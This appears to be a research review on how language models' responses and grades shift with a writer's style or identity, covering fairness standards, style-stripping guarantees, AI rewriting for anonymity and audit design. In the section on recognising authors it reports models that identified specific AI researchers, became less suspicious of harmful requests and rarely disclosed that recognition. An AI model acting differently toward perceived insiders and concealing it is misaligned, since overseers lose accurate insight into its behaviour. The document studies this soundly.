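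This is the most direct evidence that a model's representation of its user can change how it responds to an identical text. The evidence applies less clearly to style. A model infers hostile intent largely from the request, so the "intent" direction may partly represent the harmfulness of the request rather than a view of the user. The directions for intent, hostility, distrust of AI and intolerance of AI errors were also nearly parallel, which suggests that the model doesn't separate them well. For traits that style often reveals, such as gender and education, the study gives examples of changed answers but doesn't measure whether the answers got better or worse.

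*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on marking. Seven LLM judges scored answers to 4,500 questions with and without irrelevant cues. Some cues were statements about the author, added to an unchanged answer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, labelling an answer as the work of GPT-2, a very old model, lowered its score by an average of 0.38 points on a ten-point scale. Attributing it to a member of a disliked group, such as "an extremist", lowered it by 0.94. Other cues changed the wording and implied nothing definite about the author. An unfavourable change of length lowered the score by 0.60 points, and an unfavourable change of tone by only 0.07.

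For three of the cues, the researchers then computed the direction in which the cue had shifted the judge's activations. Adding this direction when the judge read an answer without the cue reproduced the unfair score, and subtracting it when the judge read an answer with the cue returned the score to near normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

Xu and colleagues computed each direction from cases in which the cue lowered the score, so the direction might simply represent "give a lower mark". To check, they swapped in the direction for a different cue. The effect was less than half as large but still about three to four times that of a random direction, so the directions are partly specific to each cue and partly shared. They claim that the direction is enough to control the score, but not that the judge normally arrives at unfair scores this way.

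The same tools could test whether the penalty for non-native phrasing in essays depends on a guess about the writer, but none of these studies has used them this way. Researchers could find the direction that corresponds to a plain statement that the writer is not a native speaker, subtract it while the judge marks essays with non-native phrasing, and see whether the penalty shrinks. If it did, and subtracting a random direction or one for an unrelated trait did not shrink it, the penalty would probably depend on such a guess.

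### Recognising a particular person

The leading models can name many individual authors, as well as guess what group an author belongs to. If a model identifies the author of an anonymous paper as a famous professor, it might score the paper higher for that reason.

The nearest evidence is about how models respond to users, not how they mark texts. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues) examines what happens when a model infers that its user is a specific, well-known AI researcher or works for certain AI organisations. Models can infer this from style, or more simply from the user's email address, which programming tools such as Claude Code put into the prompt. Models including Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes became less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, reported lower confidence about their own behaviour and reasoned more often. The effects varied between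 models and between individuals. According to Holmov and colleagues' summary, the models rarely mentioned that they knew who the user was.

There is also evidence that an author's reputation affects AI reviewers when they are told about it. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) varied the affiliation, gender, seniority and publication record of papers' authors. The models strongly favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. Seniority and publication record could also change the decision on a borderline paper, while gender had smaller effects. The biases were larger when the researchers looked at the probability a model gave to each possible score instead of only the score it chose. For example, a model may give two papers a 6 but assign a higher probability to a 7 for the one from a famous university.

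So models can recognise authors, and information about authors can change their scores. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether a model marks work differently because it recognised the author from the text. The two findings don't settle this, because Desai and colleagues asked their models to name the author, and a model that can do so when asked may not do it while marking. Even if it does, the recognised name might not affect the score in the way an affiliation stated in the prompt can.

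Comparing the marks of authors a model can name with those of authors it can't would not settle this, because well-known authors may write better papers. A direct test could work like this:

1. Collect unpublished work by authors the model can name from their writing and by authors it can't. Leave out texts whose subject alone gives the author away.
2. Rewrite each text twice, changing about the same amount. One version keeps the author's habits of style, and the other removes them until the model no longer names the author. People check that the two versions have the same content and are equally well written.
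3. Have the model mark both versions many times, in separate sessions that never mention authorship.
4. Compare the two groups of authors:

effect of recognition = (mark with habits kept − mark with habits removed, for authors the model can name) − (the same difference, for authors it can't)

The second group is needed because removing a writer's habits may make a text worse, or change how well it fits the model's preferences, regardless of who wrote it. The researchers would also need independent ratings of each author's reputation, because recognition might help admired authors and harm unpopular ones. The average effect could then be zero even if both effects were large.

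Such a test is feasible. Suppose the model marks each version ten times, and repeated marks for the same text have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is within the range that AI reviewers showed for unchanged papers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 points, the researchers would need a little over 300 texts in each group, or about 12,500 marks in total. They would need more texts if rewriting affects some texts much more than others.

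A simpler test would not require rewriting the texts. Researchers could take several texts by the same author, only some of which the model recognises, and have the model mark each one with and without the author's name. If recognition already affects the marks, adding the name should make less difference to the texts the model had recognised. Using the same author for both groups keeps reputation constant. However, a printed name might trigger behaviour that recognition alone does not, as a stated race seems to do.

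## Which differences in treatment are justified

Knowing what causes a difference in treatment doesn't settle whether it is fair. A writing teacher and a physics teacher may both take off a mark because a student's sentences are clumsy, but only the writing teacher is marking what the course teaches.

### The argument that style should never matter

A simple argument would make every response to style unfair:

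1. Style is not what the model has to assess or answer.
2. Style tracks membership of social groups, such as people who share a dialect or a first language.
3. Treating people differently because of something that is irrelevant to the task and tracks group membership treats equals unequally.
4. So a model should never treat people differently because of their style.

Whether style is relevant depends on the task. People who ask about unexplained weight loss should get the same advice whatever dialect they write in, but an essay exam may test how well the student writes. The same feature can also matter for one mark and not for another. A variable name like `zhVMfD` doesn't affect whether a program works, but it makes the program harder to maintain, so it could fairly lower a mark for readability.

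Style reveals some groups much more reliably than others. Models can usually identify a learner's first language from an essay, but classifiers guess gender only moderately better than chance. A difference in treatment can also be unfair without any link to a group. For example, a judge that prefers programs with long random names gives some people marks they haven't earned. A link to a group matters because it makes the unfairness accumulate. A preference for long names may hurt a programmer in one test and help in the next, but people whose dialect lowers their marks will probably lose marks repeatedly.

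Two people are equals for a given task only if they are alike in everything relevant to it, so the claim that a model treats equals unequally fails wherever their difference in style is relevant. The claim also assumes that different treatment leaves someone worse off, but two patients who get the same advice in different words may both be well served.

The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that when a writer's style is irrelevant to the task, it should not change the facts in an answer, the quality of the answer or the mark given to a text.

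### Two standards of fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a standard that has since become well known. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P(decision if group = a | what we know about the person) = P(decision if group = b | what we know about the person)

Here a is the person's actual group and b is any other. Working out the right-hand side takes three steps:

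1. Use what we know about the person to estimate the traits that group membership did not cause.
2. Change the group and keep those traits fixed.
3. Work out everything else that would change as a result, including how the person writes, and what the decision would then be.

Hiding a writer's group from the judge is not enough for counterfactual fairness, because the group also affects how the person writes. Suppose a judge takes one point off any essay in dialect, so an essay whose argument deserves a 7 gets a 6. If the writer had grown up speaking the standard language, the same argument would have got a 7. The mark is therefore not counterfactually fair, even if the judge has inferred nothing about the writer. Kusner and colleagues contrast counterfactual fairness with ignoring protected attributes such as race for this reason.

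The standard applies to individuals, not group averages. A judge that added a point to dialect speakers' weak essays and took a point off their strong ones could leave the group's average unchanged, even though it marked each of those essays unfairly. Requiring equal averages is a different standard, called demographic parity. Researchers have disputed how closely the two standards match, as the title of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) indicates.

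The other standard is relevance. Treating writers differently because of their style is justified if style is part of what the task measures, or good evidence of what the task measures, and the difference in treatment is no larger than that warrants. When a chatbot is answering a question rather than grading, the difference is justified if it suits the user's needs.

The two standards conflict on English exams. Human raters gave German speakers' TOEFL essays high scores far more often than Japanese speakers'. Many of the Japanese speakers would probably have scored higher if they had grown up speaking German, which is much closer to English, so their marks are not counterfactually fair. But the exam measures English, so the marks can still be accurate and meet the relevance standard. Raising the Japanese speakers' marks to close the gap would mislead a university that needs to know whether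 a student can follow lectures. Conversely, a judge that rewards long random names fails the relevance standard, but it can still be counterfactually fair if no group is more likely than another to use them.

A variant called path-specific counterfactual fairness narrows the disagreement by allowing a person's group to affect a decision through some routes but not others. For example, a student's first language could be allowed to affect an exam mark through their command of English, but not through an examiner's assumptions about Japanese people. Someone still has to decide which routes are legitimate by judging what is relevant. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) argues that causal models are useful because they make such assumptions explicit.

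Relevance seems the better standard for marks, with counterfactual fairness used to check whether the task itself is fair. If a mathematics department required near-perfect English from people who will mostly write equations, the requirement could be unfair even if the exam marks were accurate.

### Essays, hedges and refusals

If a teacher gives 20 of an essay's 100 marks for clear prose and 80 for the argument, an essay can fairly lose up to 20 marks for unclear writing. It should lose more only if the reader can't follow the argument. Jadhav and colleagues told their models to ignore style, so any part of the essay penalty that came from non-native phrasing alone was unjustified.

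A judge that follows the mark scheme exactly can still give unfair marks, because the scheme may contain the wrong criteria. If students in a philosophy course only need to write clearly, but the scheme requires Standard American English, some will lose marks for no good reason, since prose can be clear in other dialects too. Counterfactual fairness helps to reveal this problem, which is easy to miss if we accept the teacher's account of what the essay should measure.

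Hedges are harder because they can carry information. Someone who has read only the abstract of a drug trial can reasonably take a hedge as a sign of weaker evidence. A reviewer with the whole paper can examine the trial itself, and after that the wording should add little:

P(strong evidence | results, hedges) ≈ P(strong evidence | results)

The reviewer should still check that the claims match the results. Hedging should help a paper whose trial was weak and count against one that undersells a strong trial. The AI reviewers' preference for confident wording doesn't fit this pattern well, since it held for both accepted and rejected papers. The preference would also be counterfactually unfair if belonging to some group made people hedge more. If authors learn that caution lowers their scores, they will stop hedging, and readers will lose a useful signal.

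Sometimes the difference seems to favour the dialect speaker, as when Gemma refused prompts in Singlish less often than prompts in standard English. Dialect isn't evidence of whether a request is harmful, so this difference fails both standards, even if it benefits the speaker. But neither standard shows which users the model is treating wrongly. The model should refuse speakers of standard English less often if the refused requests were harmless, or dialect speakers more often if they were dangerous. Less filtering doesn't always help the user either, since someone in distress might miss a warning that others receive.

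### Adapting an answer to its reader

Suppose two people ask a chatbot about the same broken program. One writes "idk why but it says list index out of range??" and the other writes "I'm getting an IndexError on the last pass through the loop." Both need the same diagnosis and fix, but the first person may also need an explanation of what an index is, which the second would find tedious.

A model can adapt the form of an answer by changing its vocabulary, length, tone or examples. It changes the substance when it gives a different diagnosis, a lower salary figure, a less thorough check or a different mark. The two can be hard to separate, because a simpler answer usually leaves something out. A practical test is whether the reader of the simpler version could still make the same decision. For example, an answer about sudden weight loss can omit the names of hormones, but not the advice to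 see a doctor.

The best argument for adapting answers to the reader is that the same answer isn't equally useful to everyone. An explanation written for a graduate is of little use to someone who doesn't know the terms, and a beginner may not know enough to ask for a simpler one. Good teachers adjust their explanations to each student. A model that ignored every clue about its readers would in practice serve those who happened to suit its default answers.

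But the model may guess wrong. If the guess is right with probability p, adapting is worthwhile on average when:

p × gain if right > (1 − p) × loss if wrong

A model should adapt its answer to a guess about the user if p > loss / (gain + loss), where p is the probability that the guess is right, gain is the benefit if it is right, and loss is the harm if it is wrong. Suppose a plain explanation gives a beginner four units of benefit and wastes one unit of an expert's time. The model should then simplify if there is more than a 20% chance that the user is a beginner. If leaving out a warning saves one unit of time for a reader who doesn't need it but causes nine units of harm to one who does, the model should be more than 90% sure that the reader doesn't need the warning before omitting it.

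An average can obscure which people the errors affect. An expert who writes informally or in learner's English may get an answer meant for beginners every time. The people affected also can't see some of these errors. An expert can tell that an explanation is too basic and ask for more detail, but a user can't see that the model left out a warning. In Tan and colleagues' study, models gave some students more praise and less substantive criticism, and a student who saw only that feedback would have had no reason to complain.

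This objection is strong against changing the substance of an answer because of a guess, but much weaker against changing its form. The model can reduce the risk by stating its assumption, for example "I'll assume you're new to Python." The assumption should be about what the user needs rather than who the user is, because a statement like "You seem to be a non-native speaker" could be both wrong and insulting.

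Style is often a poor clue to how much a person knows. Plenty of experts write informally, with "idk" and two question marks. Correct use of the term "IndexError" is better evidence of knowledge.

### What developers say their models should do

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, included a fairness rule at the highest level of authority, which neither users nor developers could override (OpenAI, 2025). Under this rule, models were to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details, which is close to the relevance standard. In the document's example, a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria, and both should get a 5.

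That case is easy because only the name differs. A harder one would be a proof by Maria with the same steps in non-native English. Under another rule, which comes closer to covering style, the facts in an answer to an objective question "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". OpenAI did allow style to affect tone, so a model could answer "yooooooooo" casually but should answer "Hello" professionally.

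OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the latest version similar in philosophy and practice to its predecessor, but criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers. In the new text, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one just because it has guessed their preferences. This guidance is directly relevant to Kearney and colleagues' finding that answers to politically charged factual questions varied with the user's identity.

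According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on the use of memories, earlier conversations and files. Under it, models should distinguish what a user has said from what the model has inferred, and should state an assumption or ask when a matter is unclear or sensitive. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. These rules aren't specifically about style, but the distinction between statements and inferences also applies to a guess based on someone's grammar.

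Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), asks Claude to adjust its answers when there are signs that a user is a minor, but not to assume a user's age from inconclusive evidence. It also tells Claude not to give a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise. The caution about age seems wise, since the models in Lee's test rarely guessed close to the right age for a 17-year-old who wrote formally.

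Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the rules show what the companies intend, not how people are treated. OpenAI's rules are also in some tension with each other. Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance as telling models to use context "silently or naturally" where possible, while KIberblick reports that models should answer fully and accurately when asked how they used it. Such answers protect users who think to ask, but someone who got a worse answer because of a guess the model didn't mention may have no reason to ask.

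## What removing style from the input can guarantee

Input-stripping removes or standardises features of a text before the model receives it. Unlike rules for how a model should treat people, it doesn't depend on the model's compliance. Under some conditions, it comes with a guarantee that holds even for a model that would discriminate if given the original text.

### Texts that become identical

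Suppose three students submit a Python function that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius:

```python
def to_celsius(f): return (f-32)*5/9
```

```python
def to_celsius( f ):
  return ( f - 32 ) * 5 / 9
```

```python
def to_celsius(temp):
    # remove the offset first
    shifted = temp - 32
    return shifted * 5 / 9
```

The formatter Black turns the first two programs into exactly the same text:

```python
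def to_celsius(f):
    return (f - 32) * 5 / 9
```

If an LLM judge receives only the formatted programs, it can't favour either of the first two students, because nothing in its input depends on which of them wrote the program. In general, for a fixed transformation T and any two texts x and y:

if T(x) = T(y), then P(output | T(x)) = P(output | T(y))

This holds for any judge, even one that is biased and can recognise thousands of programmers by their spacing, because the input no longer contains that spacing. The two students could still get different marks, since a model's output varies from run to run, but each has the same chance of getting any given mark.

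The guarantee fails if the judge receives anything else that differs between the students, such as a name, a file name or a memory of earlier conversations. It also doesn't ensure that the marks are good, since it would hold even if every program were replaced with a blank page.

The third student's program stays different after formatting, because Black keeps its variable names, its comment and its extra step. Layout also made up only 1% of the most important features for identifying programmers in Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' study, so formatting alone probably does little to hide who wrote a program.

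A stricter tool could delete the comments and rename everything in order of appearance. The third program would become:

```python
def f1(v1):
    v2 = v1 - 32
    return v2 * 5 / 9
```

The extra step remains, so this still doesn't match the other two. The new names also make the program harder to understand, which matters if the judge has to mark readability. No tool can remove every difference in structure, because a tool that gave all equivalent programs the same text could be used to decide whether any two programs are equivalent. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do that in every case.

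### Groups that become harder to tell apart

Removing style rarely makes two pieces of prose identical. Two job applicants' letters, for example, will still differ after any rewriting that keeps their content. But a weaker guarantee than identical treatment can still limit the gap between how a model treats two groups on average, such as native and non-native speakers.

It uses the total variation distance between the groups' stripped texts. For any set of possible texts, we can compare the share of group A's texts that fall in the set with the share of group B's. The distance is the largest difference that any set gives:

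distance = max over sets S of |P(A's text is in S) − P(B's text is in S)|

The total variation distance between two groups' stripped texts, meaning their texts after style is removed, is the largest difference in how often the groups' texts fall in any one set. It is 0 if both groups produce every stripped text equally often, and 1 if their stripped texts never overlap. The stripped letters that a judge accepts form one such set, so the groups' acceptance rates can't differ by more than this distance. The same limit applies to a judge that decides partly at random.

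The distance also determines how well anyone could guess a writer's group from the stripped text. Balanced accuracy is the average of a guesser's accuracy on group A and its accuracy on group B, so random guessing scores 50%. For the best possible guesser:

best balanced accuracy = (1 + distance) / 2

If no guesser can beat 60% balanced accuracy, the distance is at most 0.2, and no judge can produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points. To see why, suppose a judge accepts 70% of group A's letters and 50% of group B's. If we guess "A" for every accepted letter and "B" for every rejected one, we will be right about 70% of group A and 50% of group B, which is a balanced accuracy of 60%. A judge with a larger gap would give us a guesser that beats 60%, which we assumed was impossible.

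For marks, the limit is the distance multiplied by the range of the scale, which is 9 for marks from 1 to 10.

| Best possible balanced accuracy | Largest gap in acceptance rates | Largest gap in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 0 |
| 51% | 2 points | 0.18 |
| 55% | 10 points | 0.9 |
| 60% | 20 points | 1.8 |
| 75% | 50 points | 4.5 |

These are worst cases, and most judges will produce much smaller gaps. But the limits are loose compared with measured effects. AI reviewers scored confident papers about 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than cautious ones. To rule out a gap of more than 0.1 points between two groups, we would need to know that no guesser could be right more than about 50.6% of the time.

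The limit applies whether the judge guesses the writer's group or responds directly to the wording. However, it covers only the gap between the two groups we compare. If both groups hedge equally often, a judge could penalise hedging severely without creating a gap between them.

### Why a failed guess is not proof

The guarantee depends on the best possible guesser, and nobody can test every guesser. If a classifier guesses the group with 55% balanced accuracy, the distance is at least 0.1, but it could be much larger. A better classifier, or the judge, might use clues that this one missed. In Barkhordar and Thapa's study of AI-written code, for example, a trained classifier found clues that language models had missed.

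A small test adds further uncertainty. A guesser that gets 50 out of 100 texts right could have a true accuracy of nearly 60%. The test also needs a guesser trained on stripped texts, since one trained on the originals may fail only because the useful clues have changed.

Successful guesses are more informative. If a guesser reaches 80% balanced accuracy, some judge could produce a gap of 60 points, but the judge in use may not.

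The distance also includes real differences in content. Suppose applicants for a nursing job are more likely to have a nursing qualification if they belong to one group. A guesser can infer an applicant's group from the qualification even if the letters contain no trace of style, and a judge should use the qualification to choose a nurse. The guarantee then allows a large gap, some or all of which may be justified. Deleting the qualification would tighten the guarantee but lead to worse decisions. To measure how much style remains, researchers can write the same content in two styles, strip both versions and test whether a guesser can tell which is which.

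*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) connects guessing a person's group to a rule that US regulators use for hiring. Under this rule, a selection process has disparate impact if it selects members of a minority group at no more than 80% of the rate for the majority. Disparate impact isn't always illegal, since an employer can argue that the business needs the requirement that causes it.

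Suppose an employer selects a share β of minority applicants. To break the 80% rule, it must select at least β/0.8 of the majority, which makes the gap at least β/4. Its decisions would then let someone guess applicants' groups with a balanced accuracy of at least:

1/2 + β/8

If no guesser can reach that figure, the process can't have disparate impact. For an employer that selects 40% of minority applicants, the figure is 55%. For one that selects 4%, it is 50.5%, because selecting 4% of one group and 5% of the other is enough to break the rule. A highly selective process is therefore very hard to certify in this way. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) extends the result to thresholds other than 80%.

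Feldman and colleagues also found that better classifiers make the test more sensitive. As AI improves, a judge can find subtler traces of a person's group, but the test can also reveal those traces if it uses a more capable guesser.

### How well AI rewriting hides an author

The most common way to remove style from prose is to have a language model rewrite it. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less identifiable while preserving the content and meaning. They made two rewrites of each text and then asked Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 to name the original author. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author, averaged over the two rewrites. The journal reviews are a subset of about 700.

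| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six researchers' private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Public journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting cut the models' success on private reviews by more than 60%. Only six people wrote those reviews, so the result may not be typical. Rewriting made much less difference for stories and papers. A rewritten paper still describes the same experiments and cites the same work, and a rewritten story keeps its plot. Well-known writers remained especially easy to recognise. Opus 5.5 rated the writers of 34 stories as very familiar. It named the writer of 32 of these stories before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

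The remaining risk is probably greater than the table suggests, because the researchers didn't test the rewrites on Fable 5.2, which was the best model at naming who wrote the originals.

*Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) reports much better protection. A simple prompt to "write differently" reduced the accuracy of attribution models to near chance while keeping the meaning of the text. Open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters consistently worked better than much larger commercial ones. These smaller models can run on a personal computer, so a whistleblower wouldn't have to send the original text to a company. Adding a persona or sample texts to the prompt often made the protection worse.

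The results of Wang and of Desai and colleagues may differ partly because of their tests. Some of Wang's experiments used texts on the same topic, where content does little to identify the author. Desai and colleagues tested newer models, which have a lot of information about many writers, on texts whose content could identify their authors. Wang's result shows that rewriting can defeat particular attribution models, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a stronger one.

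A model that fails to name the author may still be able to guess the author's group. GPT-4o, for example, could still identify language learners' first languages from paraphrased essays more often than chance.

### Rewriting programs

AI can also rewrite a program's names and structure, which a formatter leaves alone, but it may break the program. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) trained a classifier to identify the software project a piece of Java code came from. It was right 95% of the time on new code from the same projects. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite ten pieces of code with several prompts, producing 160 versions.

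The classifier failed to recognise 24% of GPT-3.5's versions and 29% of GPT-4's. Translating the code into C++ and back worked best, at 35%. Breaking the task into a series of prompts also helped, raising the evasion rate from 17.5% with a single prompt to 35%.

The researchers could test only 80 of the versions to see whether the code still worked. Of these, 46 passed all the tests and 33 failed to compile, often because the model had changed a name or data type that other parts of the project relied on. Only 8 of the 80 both worked and went unrecognized.

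The models are several generations old, and current ones would probably break far fewer programs. The study also measured recognition of projects rather than people. Code from one project tends to share libraries and subject matter as well as style, so changing the style may not be enough to hide its origin. Automatic rewriting reduced GPT-4o's success much more in Choi and colleagues' experiments, which compared programs by individual programmers.

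### Lost meaning and remaining clues

Tests can catch many of the errors that rewriting introduces into code, but prose has no equivalent check, and small changes in wording can change its meaning. For example, GPT-4o mini dropped the mention of English when it paraphrased a learner's phrase about learning English as "seeks ways to improve their skills".

A rewriting model can also respond to style. For example, it may misread the habitual "be" in African American English and so change what a sentence means. The judge then receives fluent standard English with no sign of the change. If the rewriting model makes more mistakes with one dialect than with another, speakers of that dialect will get worse answers even from a judge that treats everyone alike. The unequal treatment has then only moved to the rewriting step, where it may be harder to notice.

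Even a perfect rewrite can leave content that identifies the writer. Wang describes a lawsuit that the games company Machine Zone brought against an anonymous reviewer who had criticized it on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate employers. The company wanted Glassdoor to identify the reviewer, but an appeals court ruled against it. Wang points out that the review contained the phrase "a total value 3 billion dollars", and that an investigator could look for the same missing "of" in employees' emails. Rewriting would fix the grammar, but the review also discussed what the chief executive had told staff about an investment and complained that some teams had more work than others. Those details could narrow the search to people who had heard the announcement and to certain teams.

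Deleting particular details is a more targeted approach. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) tested it on text embeddings, lists of numbers that computers use to compare the meanings of texts. In one example story, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In a second, Jelani does the same, and in a third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of 14 embedding models rated the two stories about Alejandro as more similar to each other than the two about feeding the bird.

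Manchanda and Shivaswamy had a language model remove names before the comparison, which improved performance on two practical tasks without retraining. If two texts differ only in a name, deleting it makes them identical, and the exact guarantee applies. But texts usually differ in other ways too. For example, a pronoun such as "he" still reveals a character's gender. Removing names can also make a story with several characters confusing.

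### Information outside the text

Removing style from a text may not hide who wrote it, even if it is done perfectly, because the model may receive information about the person from another source. For example, when a user has logged in with an Anthropic account, Claude Code puts their email address into the model's context. Because of this, a model quoted the account holder's address in an early run by Desai and colleagues. In later tests, the researchers ran Claude Code in an isolated environment, replaced its standard instructions, switched off its tools and removed the address.

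Removing the address may not be enough. According to Zhong and colleagues, a model can also identify the user from folder names, saved memories or the settings of Git, a program that records changes to code.

They also tested whether this information affects grades. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same conversations between users and AI assistants from 1 to 10 while its context identified different people as its user. Its grades averaged 0.11 points lower when the user was a well-known figure in AI than when the user was a member of the general public. The main experiment supplied the user's email address and a memory file with their name and background, but the address alone produced a similar pattern.

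The effect is small, and it concerns the person who asked for the grade, not the author of the work. But people often ask a model to assess their own writing or code, and then they are the same person. Rewriting the graded text could not have removed this difference, because the text was already identical. Someone who wants the exact guarantee has to check everything that reaches the model.

### Replacing the text altogether

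A form can remove much more style than a rewrite does. Instead of writing a message, a patient could select a symptom, its duration and its severity from lists. The two versions of the question about weight loss, one with "I have had" and one with "I done had", would lead to the same entries:

```
symptom: weight loss
cause known: no
duration: 2 days
```

The judge's answers would then have the same distribution for both patients. But a form leaves out anything its designer didn't think of. A box for other comments would help, but it would let style back in. Patients may also use a severity scale differently, so their choices can still reflect their background.

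If a language model fills in the form from the patient's message, the patient's style may affect what it enters. This is easier to check for in the form than in a free rewrite, because the form has only a few entries. Researchers can give the model the same message in two dialects and see whether any entry changes.

For programs, unit tests can replace reading the code. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result, for example that `to_celsius(212)` returns 100. If the mark depends only on which tests a program passes, all three students at the start of this section get the same mark. Unlike a formatter, unit tests also remove the effect of names, comments and structure. In Moon and colleagues' study, a comment that says "correct code" made GPT-4o accept more incorrect programs, but such a comment has no effect on a test's result.

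Tests measure only part of a program's quality, however. They can miss errors on inputs that nobody thought to try, and they can't show whether another programmer could understand or maintain the code. A teacher could use tests to mark whether a program works and have a judge read the code only to mark its readability. The guarantee would then cover only the mark from the tests.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee for free text. It requires the rewriter to choose its output partly at random, so that no rewrite is much more likely for one original than for another. For any two texts x and y, and any set S of possible rewrites:

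P(rewrite of x is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(rewrite of y is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. No guesser can then tell which of two texts the rewriter received, or which of two groups the writer belongs to, with a balanced accuracy above:

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With an ε of 0.4, the limit is about 60%, so the gap in acceptance rates can't exceed about 20 points. The limit applies to every possible guesser, including ones nobody has built yet, so it avoids the main weakness of testing a rewriter with a particular classifier.

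But the requirement covers any two texts, even ones with different content. With an ε of 0.4, the rewrite of a message about chest pain would be almost as likely to come from a message about a sprained ankle, so a model couldn't give useful medical advice based on it. A larger ε preserves more of the meaning but soon makes the guarantee almost worthless. At an ε of 5, a guesser could be right more than 99% of the time. Adding noise to each word separately doesn't solve this, because the values of ε add up, giving a total of 40 for a hundred words with an ε of 0.4 each.

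A rewriter could instead meet the requirement only for pairs of texts with the same content. It would then have to hide the difference between "I have had" and "I done had", but not the difference between "chest" and "ankle". To prove that it did so, its designers would need an exact definition of when two differently worded texts have the same content, and nobody has one for ordinary prose.

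## What behavioural audits can show, compared with removing style

A behavioural audit tests the model without changing people's writing. The auditor gives the model counterfactual pairs, which have the same content in different styles, and checks whether its answers or marks differ. Defining "the same content" in general is the main obstacle to a guarantee for prose, but an audit only needs readers who can judge particular pairs. The result applies only to the model and the kinds of text tested. If removing style makes two texts identical, however, no judge can use style to treat their writers differently, even one that nobody has tested.

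### How to run an audit

Suppose a university uses an LLM judge to mark the arguments in history essays, and wants to know whether non-native phrasing lowers the marks. An audit could work like this:

1. Choose one feature of style, the mark it should not affect, and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Take real essays and rewrite each one twice, with and without non-native phrasing, so that any side effects of rewriting fall on both versions.
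3. Have readers who don't know the purpose of the test check that the two versions make the same argument. Measure the style as well, to confirm that it differs.
4. Have the judge mark each version in a separate session, with the same instructions as in real use. Repeat some of the marks to find out how much they vary by chance.
5. Compare the two marks within each pair.
6. Run the same test on a judge that is known to be biased, as a positive control.

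Checking that the versions differ in style matters because a judge can't respond to a difference that isn't there. In the peer-review experiment, Macharla Vasu and colleagues scored each version for its range of vocabulary. The native versions averaged 63.9, the original papers 60.8 and the non-native versions 58.0.

An auditor should also vary the judge's instructions, in case the result depends on how they are phrased. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 shorter instructions, it still scored the confident version of a paper above the cautious one at least seven times as often as the reverse, and native wording still made no significant difference.

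The AI reviewers gave native and non-native papers nearly the same overall scores, but they praised the presentation of native papers slightly more often (by 3.0 percentage points) and criticised it slightly less often (by 2.4 points). Authors who read the reviews and editors who rely on them would see this difference, but an audit of scores alone would not detect it.

Missing answers can also hide a difference. Zhao and colleagues found that one general-purpose Qwen model gave a verdict in the required format for only about 44% of programs, and often kept writing until it reached the length limit. If a judge fails this way more often with one dialect than another, an auditor who discards the failures will miss the difference. Zhao and colleagues also recommend swapping the order of the texts when a judge compares two side by side, since many judges favour the text in one position.

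### Testing the test

If an audit finds no difference, the judge may be fair or the test may be too weak. To tell which, Macharla Vasu and colleagues created biased reviewers by adding an instruction to put substantial weight on a paper's "linguistic style and overall presentation". They repeated the comparison of native and non-native versions on 126 papers. The table shows the percentage of papers whose native version scored higher, followed by the percentage whose non-native version did. The last column gives the ratio for the biased reviewer.

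| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Biased instructions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 / 13 | 27 / 4 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 / 21 | 44 / 10 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34 / 30 | 35 / 16 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 19 | 16 / 6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 19 / 13 | 28 / 17 | 1.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 38 / 35 | 37 / 37 | 1.0 |

The biased GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as it scored the non-native version higher. The rewrites therefore differ enough for GPT-5.5 to distinguish them, and the test can detect a preference when there is one. This makes the result for the ordinary GPT-5.5, which showed no significant preference, more informative.

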